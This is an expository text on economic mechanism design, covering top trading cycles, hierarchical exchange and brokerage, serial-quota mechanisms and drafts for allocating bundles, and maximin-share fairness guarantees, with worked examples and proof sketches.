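Jinpeng Ma proved in 1994 that when each agent owns one object and preferences are strict, top trading cycles is the only mechanism that is efficient, strategyproof and individually rational. Ma did not assume non-bossiness, but top trading cycles is also non-bossy.

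In the example, individual rationality means that agents 1, 2 and 3 can each receive only their favourite room or their own. If one of them keeps her room, the agent who wants it must keep hers, and so on around the cycle. So either all three trade or none does, and efficiency requires the trade. Suppose agent 1's ranking is $b, c, d, a$ instead. By strategyproofness she still gets $b$. Agent 2 then can't keep $b$, so she gets $c$, and agent 3 gets $a$. Repeating such steps covers all reports with the same favourites, and the same argument then applies to the remaining agents.

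Svensson proved a similar result in the 1999 paper that contains his theorem on neutral mechanisms. When agents already own the goods, a mechanism is strategyproof, individually rational and Pareto consistent if and only if it is the core mechanism. An allocation is in the core if no group could redistribute the objects its members own so that one member does better and none does worse. When preferences are strict, the core contains exactly one allocation, and top trading cycles finds it.

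Ma's theorem requires efficiency, a condition on all the agents together. Ekici and Yenmez (2026) show in *Minimally rational reallocation of objects* that pair rationality, a condition on pairs of agents, can replace it. Pair rationality excludes an allocation if two agents could instead swap the objects they own, leaving one better off than under the allocation and the other no worse off. In the example, the allocation in which everyone keeps her own room satisfies both individual and pair rationality. But a strategyproof mechanism that satisfies both conditions at every profile must carry out the three-way trade.

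Some exchanges limit the number of participants in a trade, as kidney exchanges do for logistical reasons. Ekici and Yenmez show that if every trading cycle must be smaller than the whole market, no strategyproof mechanism can satisfy even weakened versions of these conditions.

If agents can trade only through two-way swaps, every possible swap can leave two agents who would rather have swapped with each other, even when everyone reports truthfully. Suppose agents 1, 2 and 3 own $a$, $b$ and $c$ and rank them $b, c, a$; $c, a, b$; and $a, b, c$, respectively. If agents 1 and 2 swap, agents 2 and 3 would both rather have swapped with each other. If agents 2 and 3 swap, the same is true of agents 1 and 3, and if agents 1 and 3 swap, it is true of agents 1 and 2.

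### Inheriting objects

Top trading cycles requires every object to have an owner, but the rooms in a new building have none. Pápai showed in 2000 that the mechanism can assign ownership itself. In her hierarchical exchange mechanisms, an agent may start with several objects or none, and agents trade as in top trading cycles. When an agent leaves with one object, any others she owned pass to remaining agents under a fixed inheritance rule, which can depend on which agents have left and which objects they took.

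Suppose agent 1 owns $a$ and $b$, agent 2 owns $c$ and agent 3 owns nothing. Agent 1 wants $a$ most, and the other two want $b$ most. Agent 1 takes $a$, and one of the others inherits $b$. If agent 3 inherits $b$, she takes it and agent 2 keeps $c$. If agent 2 inherits $b$, she takes it and agent 3 inherits $c$.

If one agent initially owns every object and a single agent inherits all the remaining objects each time someone leaves, the result is a sequential dictatorship. If each agent initially owns one object and there are no other objects, the result is top trading cycles.

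The inheritance rule must never take an object away from an owner who is still waiting. Suppose agent 2 owns $c$ but would lose it to agent 3 as soon as agent 1 took $a$. Agent 2 ranks the objects $a, c, b$, agent 1 most wants $a$, and agent 3 most wants $c$. If agent 2 reports her ranking truthfully, she waits for $a$, agent 1 takes it, and agent 3 then takes $c$, so she gets neither. She would do better to claim that $c$ is her favourite and take it in round one.

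### Brokers

Hierarchical exchange does not cover every efficient and group strategyproof mechanism. Pycia and Ünver found the rest by adding a weaker form of control called brokerage. A broker can trade the object she controls for one that someone else owns, but she cannot keep it for herself while an owner who wants it remains.

Suppose agent 1 brokers $a$, agent 2 owns $b$ and agent 3 owns $c$. Agents 2 and 3 both rank $a, b, c$. The procedure is the same as before, except that agent 1 must point to her favourite room other than $a$ until the others have left.

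| Agent 1's ranking | Agent 1 receives | Agent 2 receives | Agent 3 receives |
|---|---|---|---|
| $a, b, c$ | $b$ | $a$ | $c$ |
| $a, c, b$ | $c$ | $b$ | $a$ |

In the first case agent 1 trades $a$ to agent 2 for $b$, and in the second she trades it to agent 3 for $c$. Under hierarchical exchange, whoever owned $a$ at the start would receive it in both cases, because everyone ranks it first. The mechanism is still non-bossy, since agent 1 can't change who gets $a$ without changing her own room. She also can't get $a$ for herself by waiting, because an owner who wants $a$ will wait for it too.

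Pycia and Ünver call the general procedure trading cycles and prove that a mechanism is efficient and group strategyproof if and only if it belongs to this class. The designer specifies who controls each remaining object after each history, and whether that agent owns or brokers it. When there are more objects than agents, these rights must meet several conditions:

- At most one object has a broker at any time, and the broker controls nothing else. The last remaining agent owns everything left.
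- An owner keeps her objects until she leaves. A broker keeps her role as long as at least two earlier owners remain; if only one remains, that owner may take over the brokered object.
- If an owner leaves with an object that another agent controlled, that agent inherits the departing owner's other objects.

The procedure needs some changes when there are exactly as many objects as agents. With three of each, for instance, all three objects can have brokers at once, which early drafts of the paper wrongly ruled out.

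The central step in the proof recovers these rights from the mechanism's outcomes alone. Suppose everyone ranks some object $h$ first in an efficient and group strategyproof mechanism. Either the same agent always gets $h$, and so owns it, or the same agent always gets her second choice, and so brokers $h$. The same test works after some agents have left.

This also explains why so few mechanisms remain once neutrality is required. When there are more objects than agents, at every stage some agent owns at least one object. If renaming the objects must not matter, she must own all the remaining objects, so she is a dictator for that stage.

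Pycia and Ünver illustrate a practical use of brokerage with a manager who wants to assign tasks efficiently but would like to avoid giving one employee a task she is bad at. With hierarchical exchange, the manager would have to give all the tasks to the other employees at first, and this employee would wait to inherit one. If the employee instead brokers the task she is bad at, she can trade it for a better one from the start.

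Brokers allow a manipulation that hierarchical exchange avoids, in which two agents misreport their preferences and then swap rooms. In the three-agent mechanism, suppose agent 1 ranks $a, c, b$, agent 2 wants $b$ most and agent 3 wants $a$ most. If all are honest, agent 2 keeps $b$ and agent 1 trades $a$ to agent 3 for $c$. But if agent 1 reports $a, b, c$ and agent 2 claims to want $a$ most, they trade with each other, so agent 1 gets $b$ and agent 2 gets $a$. If they then swap rooms, agent 1 has her favourite instead of $c$, and agent 2 still has $b$.

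Neither lie would have changed anything on its own. Pápai's reallocation-proofness condition rules out such schemes, and she proved that hierarchical exchange mechanisms are exactly the efficient and group strategyproof mechanisms that satisfy it. Whether a designer needs the condition depends on whether agents can swap afterwards. Pycia and Ünver point out that students usually can't trade dormitory rooms without the school's approval.

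### Ties in preferences

All of these results assume strict preferences. If owners may be indifferent between objects, no mechanism is efficient, individually rational, strategyproof and non-bossy. To see why, suppose a mechanism has all four properties, three agents own $a$, $b$ and $c$, and agent 1 is indifferent among all three objects.

First, let agents 2 and 3 both rank $a, b, c$. Efficiency requires that agent 1 get $c$, since anyone else holding $c$ would gain by swapping with her. If agent 1 instead reports the strict ranking $c, a, b$, then by Ma's theorem she trades $a$ for agent 3's $c$. Agent 1 gets $c$ under both reports, so by non-bossiness agent 3 must also get $a$ when agent 1 is indifferent.

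Next, let agents 2 and 3 both rank $a, c, b$. By the same reasoning with agents 2 and 3 swapped, agent 1 gets $b$ and agent 2 gets $a$.

Finally, let agent 2 rank $a, b, c$ and agent 3 rank $a, c, b$. Only agent 3's report differs from the first case. She got $a$ there and still ranks it first, so by strategyproofness she gets it again. Only agent 2's report differs from the second case, so by the same argument agent 2 also gets $a$. They cannot both get $a$, so no such mechanism exists.

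The difficulty is that agent 1 is happy to give up $a$, and someone must decide who gets it. *The difference indifference makes in strategy-proof allocation of objects* (Jaramillo and Manjunath, 2012) generalizes top trading cycles to preferences with ties, keeping the other three properties but giving up non-bossiness. Requiring group strategyproofness doesn't help. Pycia and Ünver cite a 2002 result by Lars Ehlers that no mechanism is both efficient and group strategyproof when agents can be indifferent among objects, even if individual rationality is not required.

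### Consistent tie-breaking in place of neutrality

Feng and Coreno return to strict preferences and look for other requirements that could produce serial and sequential dictatorships. When agents submit identical rankings, the mechanism must favour one of them, and the requirements concern whether it always favours the same one.

Fair treatment of equals means that it does. For any agents $i$ and $j$ and any profiles $R$ and $R'$ with $R_i = R_j$ and $R'_i = R'_j$,

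$$f_i(R) \mathrel{P_i} f_j(R) \quad \text{implies} \quad f_i(R') \mathrel{R'_i} f_j(R').$$

Pairwise tie-breaking is weaker because it applies only if the other agents submit the same reports in $R$ and $R'$. Which agent of the pair is favoured can therefore depend on what the others report, but not on the ranking that the pair share.

Neither condition is a version of neutrality. A serial dictatorship that never assigns a certain spare room treats equals fairly but isn't neutral. The neutral mechanism in which agents 3 and 4 swap places when agents 1 and 2 submit different rankings violates fair treatment of equals.

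All three theorems assume non-wastefulness and strategyproofness, but their other assumptions differ. One of these is the identical-preference lower bound, which guarantees each agent at least what she would get if everyone shared her ranking.

| Theorem | Added requirements | Mechanisms that remain |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Fair treatment of equals | Serial dictatorships |
| 2 | Pairwise tie-breaking and non-bossiness | Sequential dictatorships |
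| 3 | Pairwise tie-breaking and the identical-preference lower bound | Serial dictatorships |

The first theorem requires neither neutrality nor non-bossiness. Suppose the mechanism favours agent 1 over any other agent whose report matches hers. By non-wastefulness, someone gets agent 1's favourite object. If agent 2 got it, then by strategyproofness she would still get it after copying agent 1's report. Their reports would then match and agent 2 would do better than agent 1, which contradicts fair treatment of equals. So agent 1 always gets her favourite, and the same argument applies to the next agent in the order.

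Fair treatment of equals has this effect only when combined with strategyproofness. Immediate acceptance with a common priority order is not strategyproof, but it also treats equals fairly, because two agents with the same report apply for the same objects in the same rounds and the one with higher priority wins.

In the second theorem, pairwise tie-breaking helps ensure efficiency. Suppose agent 1 holds $x$, agent 2 holds $y$, and each prefers the other's object. By Maskin monotonicity, the allocation stays the same if both rank $x$ first and $y$ second, and also if both rank $y$ first and $x$ second. Agent 1 therefore gets the object they both rank first in the first case, and agent 2 gets it in the second, although only their shared ranking has changed. Pairwise tie-breaking does not allow this, so no two agents would want to swap.

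Feng and Coreno also read the theorems as statements about what other mechanisms must do:

- Any non-wasteful and strategyproof mechanism that isn't a serial dictatorship must sometimes favour one member of an identically reporting pair and sometimes the other.
- If the mechanism is also group strategyproof but not a sequential dictatorship, such a reversal must occur even when only the pair's shared ranking changes.
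- If a non-wasteful and strategyproof mechanism meets the identical-preference lower bound but isn't a serial dictatorship, it must also reverse its treatment of some pair when only their shared ranking changes.

The first kind of reversal occurs in the sequential dictatorship where agent 2 picks before agent 3 if agent 1 chooses $a$. Even if agents 2 and 3 submit the same ranking throughout, agent 1's choice determines which of them does better. This mechanism also violates the lower bound. When all three agents rank $a, b, c$, agent 2 gets $b$. If agent 1 instead ranks $b$ first, agent 3 picks next and takes $a$, leaving agent 2 with $c$.

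Top trading cycles meets the lower bound. If everyone shares an agent's ranking, no one trades, so when every object has one owner, the bound only guarantees that she does at least as well as by keeping her own. The mechanism must therefore change who wins a tie between two agents only because their shared ranking has changed. It does so in the opening example, where agent 1 wins if both want $a$ and agent 2 wins if both want $b$. Feng and Coreno argue for pairwise tie-breaking on the grounds that a shared report gives no reason to favour either agent. But if agent 2 already lives in $b$, that is a reason to favour her when both want $b$, even though it isn't in the reports.

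If agents can refuse every object, the first two theorems still hold for individually rational mechanisms, but the third does not. Suppose agent 1 picks first, then agent 2, then agent 3, except that agents 2 and 3 swap places if agent 1 refuses every room and ranks $b$ above $a$. Her refusal leaves an extra room for the others, so neither falls below the lower bound. The mechanism is individually rational and meets all the requirements of the third theorem, but it is bossy because agent 1 can change the order in which the others pick by reranking rooms she refuses.

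## Which mechanisms satisfy the axioms when agents receive several objects?

When each agent receives one object, only serial dictatorships satisfy all three axioms. When agents can receive several objects, as heirs dividing a parent's belongings usually do, a designer must also decide how many each agent can take. The mechanisms that satisfy the axioms still let agents pick in a fixed order, but the proof is harder because an agent may now prefer two mediocre objects to one good one.

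### Preferences over bundles

There are $n$ agents and a set $O$ of $m$ goods. A mechanism gives each agent $i$ a possibly empty bundle $f_i(R) \subseteq O$. No good goes to two agents, and some goods may remain unassigned. Each agent has a strict preference over all $2^m$ bundles. The definitions of strategyproofness, non-bossiness and neutrality stay the same, with bundles in place of objects. Neutrality also requires that if agents can report a preference, they can also report any preference obtained from it by renaming the goods.

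Three sets of preferences are important here:

- Preferences are monotone if an agent prefers every bundle to any smaller bundle contained in it.
- They are additive if each good has a value and an agent compares bundles by their total values. To keep preferences strict, no two bundles may have the same total.
- They are lexicographic if an agent ranks the single goods and compares two bundles by the highest-ranked good that belongs to only one of them. An agent who ranks $a, b, c$ prefers $\{a\}$ to $\{b, c\}$.

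Every lexicographic preference is additive, since the values 4, 2 and 1 produce the ranking in the example, and every additive preference with positive values is monotone. With three goods, there are 6 lexicographic preferences, 12 additive ones and 48 monotone ones. A theorem about one of these sets does not automatically apply to another, because a larger set gives agents more ways to misreport but also contains more profiles at which a mechanism could behave unexpectedly.

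### Picking a bundle in one turn

In a serial-quota mechanism, the designer fixes an order of the agents and a quota $q_k$ for each of them, with $q_1 + \dots + q_n \leq m$. If the order is $1, 2, \dots, n$, then

$$f_k(R) = \text{the } R_k\text{-best bundle of at most } q_k \text{ goods in } O \setminus \big(f_1(R) \cup \dots \cup f_{k-1}(R)\big).$$

A serial dictatorship is a serial-quota mechanism in which every quota is 1. Serial-quota mechanisms satisfy the three axioms for the same reasons serial dictatorships do. They are strategyproof because each agent gets her favourite bundle from what earlier agents have left, non-bossy because an agent who takes the same bundle leaves the same goods for everyone after her, and neutral because neither the order nor the quotas depend on particular goods.

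Each agent must take her whole bundle in one turn. Otherwise, as Hosseini and Larson (2015) show in *Strategyproof Quota Mechanisms for Multiple Assignment Problems*, an agent can gain by not taking her favourite good first. Suppose agent 1 picks one good, then agent 2 picks one, then agent 1 gets the last. Agent 1 ranks the goods $a, b, c$ and agent 2 ranks them $b, c, a$. If agent 1 takes $a$ first, agent 2 takes $b$ and agent 1 ends up with $a$ and $c$. If agent 1 takes $b$ first, agent 2 takes $c$ and agent 1 ends up with $a$ and $b$, her two favourites.

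### How efficiency limits the quotas

Serial dictatorships are Pareto efficient when each agent receives one object, but serial-quota mechanisms often are not. Babaioff and Manaker Morag give an example with three goods in which agent 1 picks one and agent 2 gets the other two. Agent 1 values the goods at 11, 10 and 10, and agent 2 values them at 10, 1 and 1. Agent 1 picks the first good, but both agents would be better off if they then swapped what they received.

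| Agent | Values of the three goods | Value of her bundle | Value after swapping bundles |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11, 10, 10 | 11 | 20 |
| 2 | 10, 1, 1 | 2 | 10 |

(Slightly different values would remove the ties without affecting the result.)

A trade like this is possible whenever an agent after the first picks two or more goods. The first agent may like one of her goods only slightly more than each of two goods the later agent picked, while the later agent may want the first agent's good most.

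Conversely, suppose the mechanism allocates every good and each agent after the first gets at most one. Any Pareto improvement must leave each agent who had a good with at least one, so the first agent cannot end up with more goods than before. She already has her favourite bundle of that size, so she keeps it. The others pick single goods as in a serial dictatorship, which is efficient.

On the full set of strict monotone preferences, a serial-quota mechanism is efficient if and only if it hands out every good and gives each agent after the first a quota of 0 or 1. With 1,000 goods and five agents, the first agent therefore gets at least 996. According to Babaioff and Manaker Morag, Pápai proved in a 2000 paper on quotas that the mechanisms meeting these conditions are the only ones on this domain that are strategyproof, non-bossy, neutral and efficient.

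The same paper shows that serial-quota mechanisms are still the only ones that satisfy the four conditions if every agent prefers any bundle to any other bundle with fewer goods. Later agents can then have larger quotas, so the quotas can be more equal. When all the goods are handed out, a Pareto improvement cannot give anyone fewer goods, so it cannot change the size of any bundle, for example by trading one good for two.

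John Hatfield ruled out such trades in 2009 by requiring every agent to receive exactly the same number of goods. He assumed responsive preferences, meaning that an agent always gains by replacing a good with one she ranks higher. Under these assumptions, the strategyproof, non-bossy and efficient mechanisms are sequential dictatorships, in which the next picker can depend on what earlier agents took, and those that are also neutral use a fixed order.

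Hosseini and Larson allow unequal quotas but assume lexicographic preferences. An agent with such preferences never gives up her favourite good for two others, so agent 1 would refuse the swap in the example. Their quotas can leave goods unassigned, in which case handing out more goods would be a Pareto improvement. They therefore use a weaker condition, Pareto C-efficiency, which compares an allocation only with others that assign the same total number of goods, $C$. They prove that with lexicographic preferences, serial-quota mechanisms are exactly the ones that satisfy both this condition and the three axioms. Without neutrality, the picking order can depend on earlier picks.

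Two earlier results also assume efficiency but not neutrality. Pápai proved in 2001 that sequential dictatorships are the only strategyproof, non-bossy and efficient mechanisms when agents can have any strict preferences over bundles, including those that treat objects as complements or substitutes. Lars Ehlers and Bettina Klaus showed in 2003 that the result still holds for responsive and separable preferences. They also found that only serial dictatorships remain if a change in the available objects must never help some agents while hurting others.

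Monte and Tumennasan (2015), in *Centralized Allocation in Multiple Markets*, reach a similar conclusion for agents who each receive one object from each of several markets, such as a flat and a parking space. The only strategyproof, non-bossy and efficient mechanisms are sequential dictatorships, on every domain that includes the lexicographic preferences. In a single market, mechanisms based on ownership and trade, such as top trading cycles, also satisfy all three axioms, but they don't when there are several markets.

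Requiring efficiency rules out some strategyproof and non-bossy mechanisms. For example, a housing office could let agent 1 pick her flat first and agent 2 pick her parking space first. If an agent's ranking of flats doesn't depend on her parking space, or vice versa, this is strategyproof and non-bossy, because a choice in one market never affects the other. But suppose both agents want the same flat and the same parking space, and agent 1 cares most about the parking space while agent 2 cares most about the flat. Agent 1 gets the flat and agent 2 gets the parking space, so both would gain by swapping both their flats and their parking spaces.

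### Without assuming efficiency

Babaioff and Manaker Morag showed that the characterization of serial-quota mechanisms holds without assuming efficiency. Suppose the possible preferences are strict and monotone, include all lexicographic preferences and remain possible when the goods are renamed. Then a mechanism is strategyproof, non-bossy and neutral if and only if it is a serial-quota mechanism, even if it can leave goods unassigned. The theorem covers all strict monotone preferences, additive preferences and lexicographic preferences. Their three inefficient mechanisms for bundles, described in the first section, show that each axiom is necessary.

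The proof begins with mechanisms that allocate every object. As in the case where each agent receives one object, strategyproofness and non-bossiness imply Maskin monotonicity: if preferences change but each agent still prefers their assigned bundle to every bundle they previously ranked below it, the allocation stays the same.

#### Efficiency on lexicographic preferences

With lexicographic preferences, the three axioms imply efficiency. Suppose the allocation at some profile has a Pareto improvement. Among the goods that an agent gains or loses in the improvement, she must gain the one she ranks highest, because losing it would make her worse off. The previous owner of that good loses it, so her bundle also changes and she too must gain a good from someone. If we trace each such good to its previous owner, we eventually find a cycle in which each agent could exchange one good for a better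 one.

In the simplest cycle, agent 1 holds $x$ and wants $y$, while agent 2 holds $y$ and wants $x$. Suppose each of them reports that she ranks the other goods in her bundle first, then the good she wants, then the good she would give up, and everyone else reports her own bundle at the top. By monotonicity, the allocation does not change.

Suppose we swap the names of $x$ and $y$ in all the reports. By neutrality, agents 1 and 2 then receive the goods they wanted. If everyone returns to her report from before the swap, each agent's bundle consists of her highest-ranked goods, so by monotonicity she keeps it. The mechanism would therefore select two different allocations at the same profile, which is impossible. The same argument applies to longer cycles.

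We can now use efficiency to show that an agent must take all her goods in one turn. Suppose agents 1 and 2 both rank the goods $a, b, c$, in that order, and agent 1 gets $a$ and $c$ while agent 2 gets $b$.

1. If both rank $a, c, b$ instead, neutrality gives $a$ and $b$ to agent 1 and $c$ to agent 2.
2. If agent 1 then reports $b, a, c$, she still gets $a$ and $b$, which are her two favourites, and agent 2 still gets $c$.
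3. If agent 2 then reports $a, b, c$, strategyproofness means that she gets either $b$ or $c$ alone. If she got $b$, she would want to trade it for agent 1's $a$, and agent 1 would agree. Efficiency rules this out, so she gets $c$ and agent 1 still gets $a$ and $b$.

At the original profile, agent 1 could therefore get $a$ and $b$ instead of $a$ and $c$ by reporting $b, a, c$, which contradicts strategyproofness.

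Therefore, when all agents have the same ranking, each receives a block of consecutive goods. By neutrality, the order and sizes of the blocks are the same for every common ranking. Their order gives the picking order, and their sizes give the quotas. Monotonicity extends the result to all other lexicographic profiles, as in the proof of Svensson's theorem.

#### The Control Lemma

With preferences that are not lexicographic, an agent may want to give up a good for two that she ranks lower, but the mechanism still cannot change the size of her bundle in response. Suppose that, at any profile, every agent switches to a lexicographic preference that puts the goods she received at the top. The allocation stays the same by monotonicity, and the quotas determine the bundle sizes at the new profile, so they also determine the sizes at the original one.

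To show that the first agent gets her favourite bundle of $q_1$ goods, Babaioff and Manaker Morag adapt two concepts from work by Georgios Amanatidis and colleagues in 2017. An agent strongly desires a set $S$ if gaining even one more good from $S$ is worth more to her than gaining everything outside $S$. Formally, for all $A \subsetneq B \subseteq S$, she prefers

$$B \quad \text{to} \quad A \cup (O \setminus S).$$

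For example, an agent who values four goods at 100, 90, 2 and 1 strongly desires the first two. An agent controls $S$ if she gets all of $S$ whenever she strongly desires it, whatever the others report.

The Control Lemma states that if an agent gets all of $S$ at even one profile where everyone strongly desires it, she controls $S$. By monotonicity, the agents can switch to suitable lexicographic preferences without changing the allocation. On lexicographic preferences the mechanism is a serial-quota mechanism, so an agent who gets all of $S$ when everyone wants it must pick first and have a quota large enough to take all of $S$. A similar switch shows that she also gets $S$ at any other profile where she strongly desires it.

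The first agent in the order therefore controls every set of $q_1$ goods. She must always receive her favourite set of that size, because otherwise she could get it by reporting that she strongly desired it, which would contradict strategyproofness. Once she has taken her bundle, the rest of the mechanism still satisfies the three axioms, so the same argument applies to the next agent.

Amanatidis and colleagues had proved the lemma for two agents with additive values, without assuming neutrality. When there are only two agents and every good is allocated, non-bossiness holds automatically. With three or more agents, the lemma can fail if the mechanism is bossy. For example, a mechanism could give agent 1's favourite good to agent 2 and everything else to agent 3. When everyone most wants $a$, agent 2 gets it, but she doesn't control it, because agent 1 could send it to agent 3 by reporting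 a different favourite.

#### A dummy agent for the leftover goods

If the mechanism can leave goods unassigned, the proof adds a dummy agent who receives any unassigned goods and whose report has no effect. The enlarged mechanism assigns every good and still satisfies the three axioms, so it is a serial-quota mechanism. The dummy agent must come last in the order because her report cannot affect her bundle. Removing her leaves a serial-quota mechanism for the original agents.

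Setting every quota to zero gives the mechanism that never assigns anything, so that mechanism is covered too. Unlike in Pycia and Ünver's model, the order here cannot depend on who has opted out, because agents want every good and so never opt out.

### Values and ties

Letting agents report numerical values instead of rankings of bundles would not allow any other mechanisms. If two reports by an agent rank all the bundles identically, strategyproofness requires that she receive the same bundle under both, since otherwise she would gain by switching from one to the other. By non-bossiness, everyone else's bundle also stays the same. The mechanism therefore cannot use how strongly agents feel. With a quota of 1, it even treats an agent who values three goods at 11, 10 and 9 exactly like one who values them at 100, 10 and 9, although only the first would prefer the other two goods to her favourite.

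The theorem doesn't settle what a mechanism does when an agent is indifferent between bundles. For example, if the first agent has a quota of 2 and values only $a$, she is equally happy with $\{a\}$ and $\{a, b\}$, so her preferences don't determine whether $b$ is left for the next agent. Still, a mechanism that satisfies the axioms at profiles without ties must work as a serial-quota mechanism at those profiles, which is enough to limit how fair it can be.

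Neutrality also becomes much more demanding. If every agent values all goods equally, renaming the goods leaves the profile unchanged, so a neutral mechanism that selects a single allocation must give all the goods to one agent or leave them all unassigned. *Who Picks First?* avoids this by allowing a rule to select several allocations, as long as every agent is indifferent between them. When an agent is indifferent between options, the tie is resolved in favour of the next picker who has a strict preference.

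### Drawing the order by lot

Serial-quota mechanisms favour agents who pick early or have large quotas. Hosseini and Larson fix the quota for each position in the order but draw the order uniformly at random. This gives agents with identical preferences identical chances, and the mechanism is still strategyproof because the draw doesn't depend on the reports.

In one example, the first of three agents picks two goods and the others pick one each. The table shows each agent's chance of receiving each good over the six possible orders of the agents.

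| Agent | Ranking | $a$ | $b$ | $c$ | $d$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $c, a, b, d$ | $3/6$ | $1/6$ | $2/6$ | $2/6$ |
| 2 | $a, c, d, b$ | $3/6$ | $0$ | $2/6$ | $3/6$ |
| 3 | $c, b, d, a$ | $0$ | $5/6$ | $2/6$ | $1/6$ |

Hosseini and Larson prove that no agent envies another's lottery if agents compare lotteries lexicographically. An agent who does this first compares the chances of getting her favourite good and considers the next good only if those chances are equal. In the example, all three agents have the same chance of getting $c$, agent 1's favourite. Agents 1 and 2 also have the same chance of getting $a$, but agent 1 has a better chance of getting $b$. Agent 1 therefore envies neither of the others.

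No one can have a better chance than agent 1 of getting agent 1's favourite good. If another agent gets it under some order, that agent must pick before agent 1, who would otherwise have taken it. If the two swap places in the order, agent 1 gets it instead, so each order that favours the other agent is matched by one that favours agent 1. A similar argument applies to lower-ranked goods when the chances of getting the higher-ranked ones are equal.

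The result depends on this way of comparing lotteries. If agent 1 has additive values of 11 for $c$, 10 for $a$, 9 for $b$ and 1 for $d$, her own lottery is worth 10.5 to her on average. Agent 3's lottery is worth about 11.3 to agent 1, because it almost always includes $b$, so agent 1 would envy agent 3.

### Drafts

Many groups divide goods by a draft, in which agents take turns picking one good at a time in a fixed sequence. *Who Picks First?*, from November 2026, characterizes all such mechanisms, including those in which an agent's turns are separated by other agents' turns. Agents report strict rankings of single goods. One bundle is at least as good as another if each good in the second can be matched with a distinct good in the first that the agent likes at least as much. Some bundles are not comparable, such as $\{a, d\}$ and $\{b, c\}$ for an agent who ranks the goods $a, b, c,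 d$ from best to worst.

A mechanism in this model is a draft if and only if it is non-wasteful, neutral and object-wise Maskin monotonic. Object-wise monotonicity requires that the allocation stay the same if every good an agent receives still ranks above all the goods it ranked above before. The proof follows the same steps as the proof of Svensson's theorem. When all agents have the same ranking, whoever gets the $k$-th-ranked good becomes the $k$-th picker, and neutrality and object-wise monotonicity extend this sequence to all other profiles.

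Strategyproofness and non-bossiness together imply monotonicity for whole bundles, and most drafts violate this condition. Suppose agents pick in the order $1, 2, 1$, agent 1 ranks $a, b, c$ and agent 2 ranks $a, c, b$. Agent 1 takes $a$, agent 2 takes $c$ and agent 1 gets $b$. If agent 1 ranks $b, a, c$ instead, $\{a, b\}$ is still her favourite pair, so bundle monotonicity requires the allocation to stay the same. But she now takes $b$ first, agent 2 takes $a$ and agent 1 gets $b$ and $c$. Object-wise monotonicity allows this change because $a$ has fallen below $b$ in her ranking.

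Every draft is non-bossy, so the violated axiom is strategyproofness. If an agent receives the same bundle under two reports, no one else picks a good from that bundle in either case. The others therefore choose as if those goods were unavailable, and their picks are the same under both reports. A draft is strategyproof only if each agent's turns are consecutive, which makes it a serial-quota mechanism.

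Separating the turns can also leave two agents with bundles of equal size that both would gain by swapping. Suppose two agents who both rank the goods $a, b, c, d$ pick in the order $1, 2, 2, 1$, so that agent 1 gets $a$ and $d$ and agent 2 gets $b$ and $c$. If agent 1 values the goods at 4, 3, 2 and 0.5 and agent 2 values them at 100, 3, 2 and 1, swapping bundles raises agent 1's value from 4.5 to 5 and agent 2's from 5 to 101. When values are additive, a serial-quota mechanism never leaves a mutually beneficial trade that keeps every bundle the same size.

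An agent who doesn't know what the others will report has less reason to misreport in a draft. *Who Picks First?* shows that no misreport can improve her worst-case or best-case result over the others' possible reports. But a misreport can still give her a better result against many particular sets of reports. When Harvard Business School allocated elective courses by a draft whose order reversed every round, students misreported substantially, which materially reduced their welfare.

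## How fair can such mechanisms be when there are many goods?

When agents can receive several goods, only serial-quota mechanisms satisfy all three axioms. A designer who wants a fair division can therefore adjust only the order and the quotas, and has to set both before seeing any reports. This makes it hard to guarantee any degree of fairness when there are many more goods than agents.

### Two standards of fairness

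Suppose agents have additive values. An agent's maximin share (MMS) is the value she could secure by dividing the goods into as many bundles as there are agents and receiving the worst one:

$$\text{MMS}_i = \max_{(B_1, \dots, B_n)} \min_k v_i(B_k).$$

If two agents both value four goods at 10, 7, 4 and 2, the best division pairs the goods worth 10 and 2, and those worth 7 and 4. The bundles are worth 12 and 11, so each agent's MMS is 11. A mechanism guarantees a fraction $\rho$ of the MMS if every agent always gets a bundle worth at least $\rho$ times her MMS.

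Envy-freeness up to one good (EF1) compares bundles instead. An agent may envy another only if removing some single good from the other's bundle would end the envy. The table shows how three procedures perform in the example.

| Procedure | Agent 1's goods | Agent 2's goods | Lowest fraction of the MMS | EF1? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quotas 2 and 2 | 10, 7 | 4, 2 | $6/11$ | No |
| Quotas 1 and 3 | 10 | 7, 4, 2 | $10/11$ | Yes |
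| Taking turns | 10, 4 | 7, 2 | $9/11$ | Yes |

With quotas of 2 and 2, agent 2 gets goods worth 6 and still envies agent 1 after the best good is removed from agent 1's bundle, because the remaining good is worth 7. Quotas of 1 and 3 do well here only because the first good is worth so much. If agent 1 valued the goods at 10, 9, 8 and 7, she would get 10, while her MMS is 17. She would also still envy agent 2 after the 9 was removed from agent 2's bundle, because the remaining goods would be worth 15 to her.

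### How much of the maximin share quotas can guarantee

With $n$ agents and $m \geq n+2$ goods, the best guarantee of any serial-quota mechanism is the fraction

$$\frac{1}{\left\lfloor \frac{m-n+2}{2} \right\rfloor}$$

of the MMS. Babaioff and Manaker Morag take this result from a 2016 paper by Georgios Amanatidis, Georgios Birmpas and Evangelos Markakis. Two unlucky cases show why no quotas can do better.

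Suppose the last agent values $n$ of the goods at 1 each and the rest at almost nothing. Her MMS is about 1. If the agents before her take $n$ or more goods in total, they may take all the goods she values. So the $n-1$ earlier agents can take at most $n-1$ goods in total. An agent with a quota of 0 would get nothing, so each of them must have a quota of exactly 1.

The next-to-last agent therefore picks a single good. Suppose she values $n-2$ goods very highly and the other $m-n+2$ at about 1 each. If the agents before her take the valuable goods, she gets a good worth about 1. But she could have divided the goods into $n-2$ bundles with one valuable good each and two bundles that split the rest evenly, so her MMS is about $\lfloor (m-n+2)/2 \rfloor$.

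Quotas of $1, \dots, 1, m-n+1$ achieve the bound. Suppose the $k$-th agent, with $k < n$, picks a good worth $x$ to her. In any division into $n$ bundles, the $k-1$ goods already taken lie in at most $k-1$ bundles. The other bundles, of which there are at least $n-k+1$, contain only goods worth at most $x$ to her, and the smallest of them has at most $\lfloor (m-k+1)/(n-k+1) \rfloor$ goods. Her MMS is therefore at most $x$ times this number, which is largest for $k = n-1$, where it equals $\lfloor (m-n+2)/2 \rfloor$. The last agent gets her full MMS because the remaining goods include at least one whole bundle.

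With 2 agents and 10 goods, the guarantee is $1/5$ of the MMS. In the worst case, agent 1 values all ten goods about equally and gets one, although her MMS is worth about five goods. With 5 agents and 1,000 goods, the guarantee falls to $1/498$. No mechanism that satisfies the three axioms can guarantee more.

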